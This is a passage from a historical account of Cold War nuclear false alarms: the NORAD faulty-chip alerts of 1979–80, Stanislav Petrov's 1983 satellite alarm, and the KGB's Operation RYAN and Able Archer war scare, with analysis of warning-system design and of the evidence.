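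SAC's duty officer alerted the crews, as he had been instructed to do on any indication of an attack. When the display cleared, SAC told the crews to shut down their engines but stay in their aircraft. The president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off and waited, according to a White House fact sheet released by the National Security Archive.

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The last two clues were available only because the fault was random. If the chip had sent the same plausible attack to every post, the officers would have had to rely on the sensors alone.

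The Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident, by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But because the conference had met, the Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for launch, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that the alarm was false. It stayed in the air for several hours. The Atlantic Command then wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles, according to Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper.

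Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data was false. They wondered whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with similar stray data. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real one.

### The fault returns

After the first June alarm, NORAD installed software meant to catch the error, then returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June, SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs because the new software had failed to stop the false message. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. This time NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. The president's airborne command post did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical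 Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a note from Odom to Brzezinski.

The official reports differ on how serious the conference on 6 June was. The GAO lists it as a threat assessment conference, which would make five in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater leave it out and count four. Odom wrote that the call stayed below that level, and Brown told Carter the next day that it had been a missile display conference. Odom and Brown were both writing within a day of the event, so the senators' count is probably right. The GAO report also mistakenly connects the Mount Hebo radar with the March alarm, although its own list puts the radar's error in October.

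Accounts of the chip appear to conflict. Hart and Goldwater wrote that NORAD reproduced the mistake on 6 June. In July, however, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been "unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests", and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Both statements can be true. The complete system repeated the error on 6 June while the chip was still in place, and the chip may then have worked normally when engineers tested it, as often happens with intermittent faults.

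If so, the engineers never saw the chip fail and had to infer that it was responsible. They had found silver tarnish on its pins, but the manufacturer Texas Instruments, a laboratory in Boulder, the contractor Ford Aerospace and chemists at the Air Force Academy all concluded that the tarnish had not caused the failure. Ford Aerospace still blamed the chip. On 17 June the Department of Defense announced that NORAD had reached the same conclusion "with high confidence". A faulty chip is the most likely explanation. No more alarms of this kind followed that summer, but NORAD had stopped using the multiplexer by then.

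### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from Gates's memoirs. Odom called Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski said he would wait for confirmation before calling Carter, and told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom then called back to say that there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before he intended to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected no launches.

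The call to Brzezinski probably took place on 3 June 1980, not on 9 November 1979, the date that Gates gave and the National Security Archive accepted in 2012. The call came at night, and the June alarm started at 2:26 a.m., whereas the November alarm happened in the morning, according to the press report summarised in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). The number of missiles also fits June better. The screens showed 1,400 in November, but on 3 June the count rose from a couple of hundred to more than two thousand, much as it does in Gates's story. Odom took part in the June call, and wrote afterwards that he had monitored it and found it "eerie". Kimball also dates the call to 3 June.

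Gates wrote that the alarm had come from military exercise tapes, a detail that belongs to the November incident, so he or Brzezinski may have combined the two. The rest of the story also needs some caution, because Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him. Brzezinski's *Missile Warning Incident* (1980), a memo sent to Carter the day after the June alarm, discusses its possible causes but does not mention a night call. And if the senators' account is right, staff at the command posts had decided within minutes that the data was false, so a long wait in which the attack seemed to be growing is unlikely. Odom probably did wake Brzezinski that night, but it is much less certain how close Brzezinski came to waking Carter.

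### What the investigators blamed

A broken chip caused the 2s. According to the GAO, that one chip could produce a valid-looking warning of nuclear attack because NORAD's software did not check outgoing messages well enough. The GAO blamed the November 1979 alarm on faulty procedures.

Both investigations also found deeper problems with the 427M system, which by 1981 had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had ordered NORAD to build it from the military's standard command computers, which were not designed to process events as they happened. The GAO found that NORAD had to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements because the computers had too little capacity. Eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices shared the work in 1975, and only one of those offices was at NORAD. The Air Force's inspector general reported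 that the system was more than three years late and $80 million to $100 million over budget.

Hart and Goldwater put more of the blame on federal purchasing rules. They complained that the Air Force had to buy warning computers under the same rules as payroll and leave-record computers, and that a typical upgrade took five to seven years. They wanted Congress to exempt the warning system. The GAO looked for a link between these rules and the false alarms and found none. It attributed the delays to divided management and the unsuitable standard computers, and thought an exemption was unnecessary. The senators also found that responsibility for missile warning was divided among four Air Force commands, but had no evidence that this had contributed to the June alarms.

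Before the November alarm, NORAD's officers knew that testing software on the live warning system was risky, and they asked for a separate computer. They told Hart that their superiors had refused the request for "lack of funds".

After the June alarms, Odom wanted an outside commission. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he told Brzezinski that the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to review the problems alone, and that a review inside Brown's department would not convince the public. Brown did bring in a task force of outside computer experts, but its job was to examine NORAD's computers and communications.

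### The repairs

The Air Force finally built NORAD a separate test facility in Colorado Springs, away from Cheyenne Mountain, with equipment that worked the same way as the live system. It cost $16 million and began operating on 29 September 1980. The approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. Engineers could now test new software, and deliberately overload it, on computers with no connection to the live displays. The GAO thought this should prevent another false alarm like the one in November 1979.

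In June NORAD could not wait for new equipment, so it switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. The backup bypassed the multiplexer and sent the same information to every command post, but NORAD lost some of the displays it used to analyse an attack in detail. The command posts also began keeping a secure telephone line open at all times, so that an officer who saw missiles on a screen could immediately ask the others whether they saw them too.

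The most important permanent repair was probably the simplest one, a change to the routine messages NORAD sent to test the lines. The old messages looked like attack warnings with the number of missiles set to zero. The new ones reported only the state of the connection and had no space for a number of missiles, so a faulty chip could still corrupt a message but could no longer turn it into an attack warning.

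NORAD also installed a display of the messages it was sending to the other command posts, with an alarm that sounded whenever a message reported attacking missiles. If the June fault had returned, NORAD's officers would have seen the same false numbers as SAC. New software tracked each message through the system to check that it went out unchanged. Engineers also added a check in which the sending computer attaches a number calculated from the message's contents and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the message changed on the way. From then on, the commander of NORAD had to release every outgoing warning.

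None of this would have stopped the October or March alarms, because the sensors were tracking real objects. The Air Force replaced the Mount Hebo radar with the new PAVE PAWS radar in California, but the GAO expected more such errors because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

The last change was to the SAC duty officer's instructions. According to Budura's paper, SAC would no longer send crews to their aircraft because of NORAD's messages alone. It would wait until NORAD expressed at least medium confidence in the warning or data directly from the sensors supported it. Some of the new procedures are still secret. In January 2025, the government declassified part of a progress report on them, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), but withheld the passage that describes what the commands had to do.

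Waiting put the bombers at slightly greater risk in return for fewer false alerts. Brown's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), another memo to Carter, explained that SAC had to react to every warning, however unlikely, because it no longer kept armed bombers in the air. Hart and Goldwater had likewise defended the June decision to start the engines as prudent. The new instruction left room for exceptions, since the officer was to compare the two sets of data "under most conditions".

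## Why did Soviet satellites report an attack in September 1983, and why did Petrov disbelieve them?

The best-known false alarm of the Cold War began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a siren sounded at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's warning satellites, about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow. A screen lit up in red with the word "launch". The computer reported that the United States had fired an ICBM and rated the report's reliability as "highest".

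The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was a software engineer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time improving the warning system's programs and worked regular 12-hour shifts in the control room to monitor their performance. He recalled in a BBC interview (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that a second siren sounded a minute after the first, followed by reports of a third, fourth and fifth missile. The message on the screen changed to "missile strike". According to the Sun Journal, about 120 technicians and officers jumped up and looked towards him, and he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down.

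Petrov's job was to tell the next command post whether the report was genuine. He could not launch anything himself. No rule limited how long he could think, but the longer he took, the less time the country's leaders would have. His crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault, while the operators who watched the satellite's pictures could not see a missile. He telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm, then waited to find out whether he was right, and after 23 minutes nothing had exploded.

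Petrov could not have hidden the alarm from his superiors. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that the computer sent it up the chain of command automatically, and that it apparently reached the General Staff in Moscow. Petrov was deciding what to tell people who already knew about the alarm. Many accounts still say he kept it from his superiors, including the BBC's introduction to the interview, although Petrov himself describes the telephone call a few paragraphs later.

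### Sunlight on clouds

The Soviet warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), looked sideways at the edge of the Earth, while the American ones looked down at it. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes their long, narrow orbits, which ranged from about 600 to almost 40,000 kilometres above the Earth. Each satellite went round twice a day and moved slowly near the top of its orbit, high above the northern hemisphere. From there, the American missile fields appeared close to the edge of the planet, so once a missile had climbed five or ten miles, its burning motor would stand out against black space.

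A satellite had this view for only about six hours a day, so the Soviet Union needed at least four for continuous coverage. The full design had nine, and seven were working in September 1983. (Forden and colleagues give nine, but Podvig's launch records show that the system did not reach that number until 1987.)

The sideways view was supposed to prevent false alarms. Snow and cloud reflect sunlight, and some of that light is infrared, like the light from a rocket motor. To reach a satellite near the horizon, the reflected light has to pass through a lot of air, which absorbs much of it. The Soviet designers had other reasons too. Their sensors and computers could not easily pick out a missile against the bright surface of the Earth. A satellite hovering over a fixed point with a good view down on the United States would also have been out of sight of any control station on Soviet territory.

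Forden and colleagues worked out what probably happened that night. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit. Northern Europe, below it, was dark, but Montana was in daylight, and by their reconstruction the satellite, the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base and the sun were in line. If there were high clouds above Malmstrom, sunlight reflected from them would have passed through less air than light reflected from the ground, so more of it would have reached the satellite.

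The alignment also changed how the clouds reflected sunlight. Clouds usually scatter it in all directions, so only a little goes any one way. Near the equinox, however, the sun could be in the right place for clouds to reflect it towards the satellite, much as a low sun glares off water. The satellite's viewing angle, which normally kept sunlight out, then let in far more of it. The computer mistook the glare for a rocket motor, and it counted more launches as other clouds began to reflect the sun in the same way.

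Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, because they inferred the clouds from the geometry. According to articles that Yuri Votintsev, a retired Soviet general, published in 1993, a Soviet investigation found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting, which supports the main point of the explanation. One semi-official Russian history puts the alarm in July, which would rule out an explanation based on the equinox, but Podvig thinks the date may be a mistake.

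Podvig explains that the designers wanted several satellites to watch the same area partly so that sunlight would not blind them all at once. This overlap guarded against missed attacks, but it would have prevented a false alarm only if the computer required two satellites to agree. Investigators traced the alarm to Cosmos 1382 alone, so either no other satellite was in position or the computer did not require a second one to confirm the launches.

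The evidence on Petrov's screen was much weaker than it looked. Five reported launches seemed more convincing than one, and the computer raised its warning accordingly, but all five reports came from the same sunlight reaching the same satellite. Petrov recalled that a detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the system accepted it. If those checks all used the same misleading signal, passing them all was little evidence of a real launch.

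### How good were Petrov's reasons?

Petrov gave his reasons in interviews after the collapse of the Soviet Union. His most famous reason was the small number of missiles. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* quotes him as saying, "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." His training had taught him to expect hundreds in an American first strike.

The report of only five missiles was good evidence against a deliberate first strike. It was also a reasonable basis for a decision, since five missiles could have killed a huge number of people but could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which could still have retaliated if Petrov was wrong.

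But Petrov's test worked only because the error was small. The number of launches reported depended on how many clouds reflected sunlight, and Forden's explanation doesn't limit it to five. He thinks the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake if the glare had produced hundreds of reports. The much larger false attacks that appeared on American screens in 1979 and 1980 would easily have been large enough to seem real by Petrov's test.

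This reasoning could also have led Petrov to dismiss a real attack. An enemy might have used a few missiles to kill the leadership in Moscow, or an American crew might have fired some without authority. The five missiles on the screen could also have been a small part of a much larger attack, because the designers had deliberately left submarine missiles out of the satellites' task.

His second reason was that the system was new and unreliable. The Soviet military had formally accepted it only in December 1982, and Russia Matters reports that it was not fully ready. Only seven of the first 13 satellites worked for more than 100 days. The satellites also carried explosives that went off if a satellite lost contact with the ground, and these destroyed 11 of the first 31 before the designers removed the charges in 1983.

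A satellite that breaks down usually reports nothing, so these failures alone were not a reason to expect false reports of launches. The software problems were more relevant, and Petrov knew the software well. He told the BBC that he was suspicious because the alarm was so strong and clear. He was not sure that a real detection could have passed all the checks under those conditions. An officer who knew less about the programs might have taken the passed checks as evidence that the attack was real.

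Someone who distrusts a warning system is as likely to doubt a real alarm as a false one. *If It's Broke, Don't Fix It* argues that after the Soviet collapse, when Russia had few warning satellites left, leaders who did not trust the system were less likely to act on any alarm, "whether real or false". The article concludes that the system's decline was less dangerous than it seemed, and that repairs could increase the danger by making leaders trust it more. That makes sense if a mistaken launch is the main worry, but it also means the satellites would have been of little use in a real attack.

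Petrov's third reason, that ground radar had detected nothing, was the weakest when he had to decide. Soviet radars could not detect a missile until it rose above their horizon. They gave at most 15 minutes' warning of an ICBM, so they would have detected nothing for about the first half of its flight even if the attack had been real. Physics Today also notes that the radars would have picked up the missiles only some minutes later. The lack of radar detections became good evidence only during the 23 minutes that Petrov waited after making his report.

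The satellite's pictures were more useful in those first minutes. Oko satellites carried smaller telescopes that showed a wide view of the Earth in visible and infrared light, so the operators could look for the missiles without relying on the computer. Petrov's instructions required him to base his decision on the computer and to treat the pictures as supporting evidence. But the pictures were less independent than radar, because they came from the same satellite and viewing angle as the alarm.

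Petrov had reasons to doubt the alarm, but he told the BBC, and later The Times of Israel, that he had put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. He still told headquarters by telephone that the system had malfunctioned, without mentioning his uncertainty.

Petrov's memories are also the only source for much of the story, including the "highest" reliability rating, the number of checks and the 23-minute wait. Accounts differ on the number of missiles. The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes*, which also drew on his recollections, reports six, with one launch followed by five more. Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account, and the Soviet investigation confirms that a serious alarm occurred. But nobody can check what Petrov was thinking in those few minutes, and he may have come to remember his reasoning as clearer than it was.

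### What happened afterwards

The Soviet military set up a high-level commission, which reported to the defence minister. The semi-official history mentions a "stern conversation" between the minister and the system's chief designer. Petrov believed that the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat because otherwise they would have to admit that the military had rushed a flawed system into service. A few days after the alarm, he received a reprimand for mistakes in his logbook. He told the BBC that he then kept quiet for ten years because he thought the failure was shameful for the Soviet army.

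After the story came out in the 1990s, Petrov received several international awards. He was living on a small military pension outside Moscow. In May 2007 he visited a preserved Minuteman launch site in the United States, and he died ten years later, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*.

Soviet engineers rewrote the computer program to filter out reflections. In March 1984 the Soviet Union also launched a warning satellite that stayed above a fixed point over the eastern Atlantic. It was the same type as the others and also looked at the missile fields from the side, but from a different direction. Sunlight could still dazzle it, though not at the same moment as a satellite above northern Europe. Podvig found that the Soviet Union had registered that position in orbit in 1981 and had planned to start using it in 1982, so the idea predated the September alarm. Forden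 and colleagues think the Soviet Union added this second view because of the alarm, which may at least have hastened the launch.

A new generation of satellites, which could detect a missile against the Earth's surface, began to enter orbit only in 1991. In 2001, a fire at Serpukhov-15 cut off contact with all four of the warning satellites Russia then had in highly elliptical orbits.

### Would a confirmed alarm have started a war?

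In the popular story, Petrov saved the world. According to the BBC, Soviet protocol was to retaliate, and retaliation would have been almost certain in the political climate of 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. In a 2000 television interview quoted by Bright Star Sound, Bruce Blair called the alarm "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war".

Podvig disagrees. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. He bases this on the steps that would have followed if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

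Petrov's report went to the command post of the early-warning army, which also controlled the radars. The headquarters of the Air Defence Forces ranked above that post, and the General Staff ranked above both. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, its duty officer would have set up a conference call that probably had to include the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could then have issued what Podvig calls a preliminary command. In peacetime the equipment physically could not carry out a launch order. The preliminary command would have connected the system so that a launch order could get through, but it was not itself an order to fire.

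The General Staff would next have waited for proof of the attack, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could have ordered a launch only after that, and they could still have decided not to. The Soviet Union was starting to prepare for a faster response in the early 1980s, but Podvig argues that this response also depended on explosions. It was meant to fire the surviving missiles while other warheads were still arriving. An American launch under attack could begin before the first explosion.

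Podvig's *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022) gives geography as one reason for this caution. The Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders, so it would have had little time to launch after radar confirmed an attack. Launching before then would have meant relying on the satellites alone.

Earlier false alarms fit his argument. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East, while showing the equipment to a visiting party official, ran the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors. A simulated missile attack from China appeared at every higher command post, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the system identified the track of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real attack. Neither alarm set off the launch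 procedure.

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command posts of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. One post obeyed, but the others recognised the mistake and ignored the order, which suggests that Petrov was not the only Soviet officer willing to doubt a machine.

Podvig's case is weakest in its evidence for how the Soviet leadership would have behaved. He acknowledges that there are almost no documents about Soviet accidents and that most of what is known comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The procedure also allowed leaders to launch on warning, although he thinks this would have been extremely risky for them. His view also appears to have changed, since the abstract of his earlier article, *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (2005), named the Soviet Union as one of only two countries that had implemented launch on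 warning.

Podvig is probably right that Petrov did not prevent a war by himself. The army command post could compare the satellite reports with the radars, which should have been detecting any real missiles about 15 minutes after the first supposed launch and would have found none. For a war to start, the leaders would have had to fire before that check was possible or ignore its result, relying on a system that had been in full service for nine months and had reported only five missiles.

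A confirmation from Petrov could still have been dangerous, because it might have led the leaders to issue the preliminary command. That would have removed the physical barrier to a launch order and given a reserve command post conditional authority to order a launch, through systems such as Perimeter. Petrov's call made the preliminary command less likely. Podvig thinks the call took courage, because the designers were especially proud that computers, not people, judged whether an attack was real.

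## Did the search for signs of attack create its own false alarm?

The alarms of 1979, 1980 and September 1983 began when machines indicated a missile attack. The Soviet Union also had people looking for signs that Western governments were preparing to launch one. Such a search can raise a false alarm even if all the equipment works and every observation is accurate, because people can misinterpret what they observe.

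In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers, with Brezhnev in the audience, that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The KGB called the resulting programme Operation RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. The National Security Archive, which published the speech from the KGB's archive in Ukraine, notes that there was no evidence that NATO intended such an attack.

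RYAN was meant to gain time. Soviet satellites could give less than half an hour's warning of an ICBM, and Andropov thought the Pershing II missiles that NATO was about to deploy in West Germany could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. But Soviet leaders reportedly believed that the United States would need seven to ten days to mobilise for a surprise attack. If intelligence officers noticed the preparations, the leaders would have days to respond instead of minutes.

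### How a list turns ordinary events into evidence

In February 1983 the KGB sent its stations abroad a list of twenty tasks. Officers had to find out where government leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. They had to report on some subjects at least once a fortnight. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes a longer East German list of signs from 1984, including unusually full car parks, officials who left dinners abruptly, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums that closed to move their collections. By 1986 RYAN, the search for signs of attack, had 292 indicators.

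Some of these signs were sensible, such as unusual activity at missile depots, which might precede an attack. But most of the events on the list also happen for other reasons. In late October 1983, American bases tightened their security after the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut, and coded messages between London and Washington increased because the United States had invaded Grenada, a former British colony. Soviet intelligence regarded both changes as possible preparations for a nuclear strike.

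A sign is good evidence only if it is much more common before an attack than at other times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one chance in 10,000 that an attack is being prepared, and that officials work late in 90 per cent of fortnights when one is being prepared and 30 per cent of fortnights when none is. Seeing officials work late then raises the chance only to about three in 10,000. Ten independent signs of the same strength would make it about six times as likely as not that an attack was being prepared. But if all ten have the same harmless cause, together they are little more evidence than one. Soviet computers had treated related signals as independent in September 1983, when they counted reflections from several clouds as several missiles.

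A military exercise is especially confusing because the people taking part do what they would do in a war. Observers see many signs of attack at once, all caused by the exercise. The KGB's instructions also made the innocent explanation harder to accept, since they warned that the West might hide its preparations "under the guise of maneuvers". The Soviet Union had itself used exercises in 1968 to cover the movement of troops into Czechoslovakia.

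Officers also had to report alarming information even if they doubted it, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. His station ignored the requests until it became clear that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983 it sent some reports that he later thought might have added to Moscow's fear. In Schelling's model, a frightened government acts on weaker evidence. RYAN could make this worse, because a frightened headquarters also demanded more of such evidence from its officers.

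The KGB wanted a computer to weigh all this. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that American investigators learned of a model with 40,000 military, political and economic factors. The model put Soviet power in 1984 at only 45 per cent of American power. That figure would have alarmed anyone who thought the United States would strike once it was far enough ahead, though it was not evidence of a planned attack.

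Miles argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983 and that nobody would have started a war because of it. That October, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the KGB had not yet made the "central and fundamental decisions" about the system. But the National Security Archive notes that he also said some officers abroad were already reporting every two weeks. The KGB was therefore collecting alarming reports before it had settled how to judge them. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, worried about "the problem of not getting deceived" and later called the effort a waste of time.

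### What NATO rehearsed in November 1983

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised ordering nuclear strikes. In 1983 it came at the end of a much larger series of exercises called Autumn Forge. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) outlines the imaginary war, which began in Yemen and spread until Soviet forces had taken Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. They then invaded West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO fired nuclear weapons at East European cities and, when the invasion continued, launched an all-out nuclear attack.

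The exercise consisted mostly of messages between headquarters, but the 1983 version was more realistic than earlier ones. According to a British report of March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive, the imaginary NATO forces had previously been on general alert from the start. This time, messages moved them up from normal readiness in stages. The message formats and the procedures for going from conventional to nuclear war were also new. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Earlier in Autumn Forge, 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

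American officials knew that the Soviet Union was nervous. The National Security Council kept Reagan, his vice-president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

### What Soviet forces did

The most detailed account of the Soviet response comes from Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe at the time. He described it in a January 1989 memo, as he was retiring as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The State Department printed the memo in *Appendix A Editorial Note*, part of a volume of its official history released in February 2021.

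On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert, with orders to staff their command posts around the clock and arm one squadron in each regiment for take-off within 30 minutes. If the order covered all the regiments, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron asked to leave off a jamming device because of an unexpected balance problem. Perroots's analysts concluded that its crews were loading real weapons in a combination they had never loaded before.

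Jones and Hoffman describe these weapons as nuclear bombs in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* (2021). The published part of the memo does not specify that the weapons for the aircraft in East Germany were nuclear. However, it quotes a second American intelligence report that the alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

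Soviet forces also suspended nearly all military flying from 4 to 10 November, apart from intelligence missions. They flew at least 36 of those, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. Jones and colleagues report that Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them. Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his medium-range missiles went on combat alert but never came close to launch. CIA staff wrote in 1989 that no Soviet strategic forces beyond the air units had gone on such high alert. Either American intelligence missed the missile alert or the alert was less serious than Yesin's words suggest.

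The exercise may not have caused the first alert. Perroots thought Able Archer had begun on the morning of 3 November, and the British report dated it from 2 November. But *War Scare* (2017), a letter in the journal *Survival*, cites an Air Force after-action report to show that the British dates are wrong and that the main nuclear phase ran from 7 to 11 November. The aircraft in East Germany therefore went on alert several days before the simulated strikes. They may have been responding to the preparatory messages, but commanders may also have planned the alert because the exercise overlapped with the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November. Soviet missile crews heard that their own alert had been raised because of the holiday.

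### Why Perroots did not raise the alert

Perroots saw the report about East Germany on the morning of 5 November and told his commander, General Billy Minter, that what it described was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether American forces should raise their alert. Perroots advised him to keep watching, because there was "insufficient evidence" to justify a higher alert. He had expected the Soviet Union to take a close interest in the exercise, and he had noticed no unusual tension in Europe.

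He did not know how much else was happening, and the report about Poland reached him only in December. The halt in flying went unnoticed for about a week because two days without flights led into a weekend and then the holiday, so each day had an ordinary explanation. American officers took signs of a real alert for ordinary events, whereas RYAN encouraged officers to take ordinary events for signs of an attack.

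Perroots later learned from Gordievsky's debriefing that KGB analysts had expected the West to attack from a NATO alert level called State Orange. On 5 November American bases were simulating that level, and some were practising preparing aircraft for combat. A real alert would have made the exercise look much more like the attack the analysts had predicted.

The decision also carried a risk, because many American aircraft would have been unprepared if the Soviet Union had been about to attack. Perroots wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known everything he learned later. More accurate information about the Soviet forces, without an explanation of why they were on alert, might therefore have led to a more dangerous decision.

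### Fear or propaganda?

American analysts now had to decide what the Soviet alert meant. Like the KGB, they found it hard to tell a pattern from a coincidence. Some officials quoted in the CIA's *Monthly Forecast and Warning Report* thought that any pattern in Soviet actions was mainly "in the eye of the beholder". One strongly disagreed with the view that Soviet talk of war was manipulation. In *Memorandum From the Vice Chairman of the National Intelligence Council Meyer*, Meyer (1984) passed on a general's suggestion that the National Security Agency re-examine its evidence to see whether the Soviet Union had behaved as if it expected a first strike.

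Two months later, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984), the official assessment, stated that analysts "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. They argued that each Soviet action had its own sufficient explanation, and that Moscow would have alerted more than a few air units if it had thought NATO might attack. They thought the KGB's instructions repeated Soviet propaganda. But they admitted that they had been unable to examine in detail how the Soviet Union had assessed recent NATO exercises.

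The British were more worried. Armstrong's *Soviet Union*, a draft minute by Britain's cabinet secretary that became public in 2013, concerned a ministers' meeting in April 1984 on what to do with the United States about the evidence of Soviet concern. Some American officials suspected the British were using the issue to get Reagan to soften his language and delay the new missiles. When the State Department asked for a version of the American estimate to share with NATO allies, the edited text did not mention Able Archer.

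Reagan seems to have had no fixed view. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them it had no such intention. The following June he called a summary of Soviet military activity "really scary". But his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled in 1988 that Reagan had thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and had seen neither as a reason to change policy.

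Perroots's memo led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to investigate. Its members and staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. In February 1990 they concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". They thought Soviet fear of an American first strike had been real, and that some Soviet forces had apparently prepared to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack.

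The board's best criticism was that the analysts of 1984 had never specified which precautions they would expect from a frightened Soviet Union, so they had little basis for dismissing the alert as too small. They had also explained away facts that did not fit. But The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* points out that the board itself had no access to Soviet archives and interviewed no Soviet officials. The board still had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviet side. It was less certain that Soviet commanders had feared a real attack under cover of the exercise, concluding that they "may have been seriously concerned" about one but that the depth of that concern was hard to gauge.

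### Evidence from the other side

Historians who later worked in the archives of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, found little sign of panic. Vojtech Mastny questioned the war scare in 2009, and Miles has made the fullest case against it. East German officers knew NATO's exercise script in advance and reported that the nuclear strikes in it did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear communications every hour and believed they would recognise a genuine order to fire.

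The Soviet leaders also behaved as though nothing much had happened. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise. By contrast, it had held an emergency meeting the day after a Soviet fighter shot down the South Korean airliner in September. On 24 November it decided not to shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace.

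Miles's strongest evidence is the date the alert ended, which he puts at 9 November, the day the exercise's imaginary war turned nuclear. Anyone who thought the exercise was cover for a nuclear attack should have been most worried then.

He also found that most accounts of a near-war depend on Gordievsky, who remembered a telegram of 8 or 9 November that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. According to Gordievsky, it suggested that a countdown to a first strike might have begun. No copy of the telegram has turned up. Gordievsky did not know about the Soviet air force's alert, and no available document connects that alert to RYAN.

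The National Security Archive disputes this reading. Days after the exercise, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. That may have been propaganda, but a confidential General Staff journal repeated the claim in February 1984. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, another senior commander, later said that he did not remember Able Archer and had felt no immediate threat of war. But he also called Autumn Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises. Soviet officers often used that name for the whole series, which included Able Archer, so their failure to remember "Able Archer" is weaker evidence than it seems that the exercise did not alarm them.

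The Politburo's silence is not conclusive either, because Andropov, the Soviet leader since 1982, was running the country from his hospital bed. Miles replies that Andropov's guards remembered no emergency visits, and that several men who deny there was a scare would have been at his bedside or close to those who were. The East German files may be misleading too. Mastny noted that the secret police shredded many papers in 1989 but kept those that made their agents look competent and peaceful.

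Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, agrees with Miles and warns historians not to rely on American archives to learn what foreign leaders believed. That warning applies to both the 1984 estimate and the board's report. Torigian also doubts that Able Archer was a severe test, since the exercise was familiar and the Soviet side knew what to expect. He thinks the September satellite alarm may be better evidence of how Soviet officers behaved under pressure.

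### The missing pages

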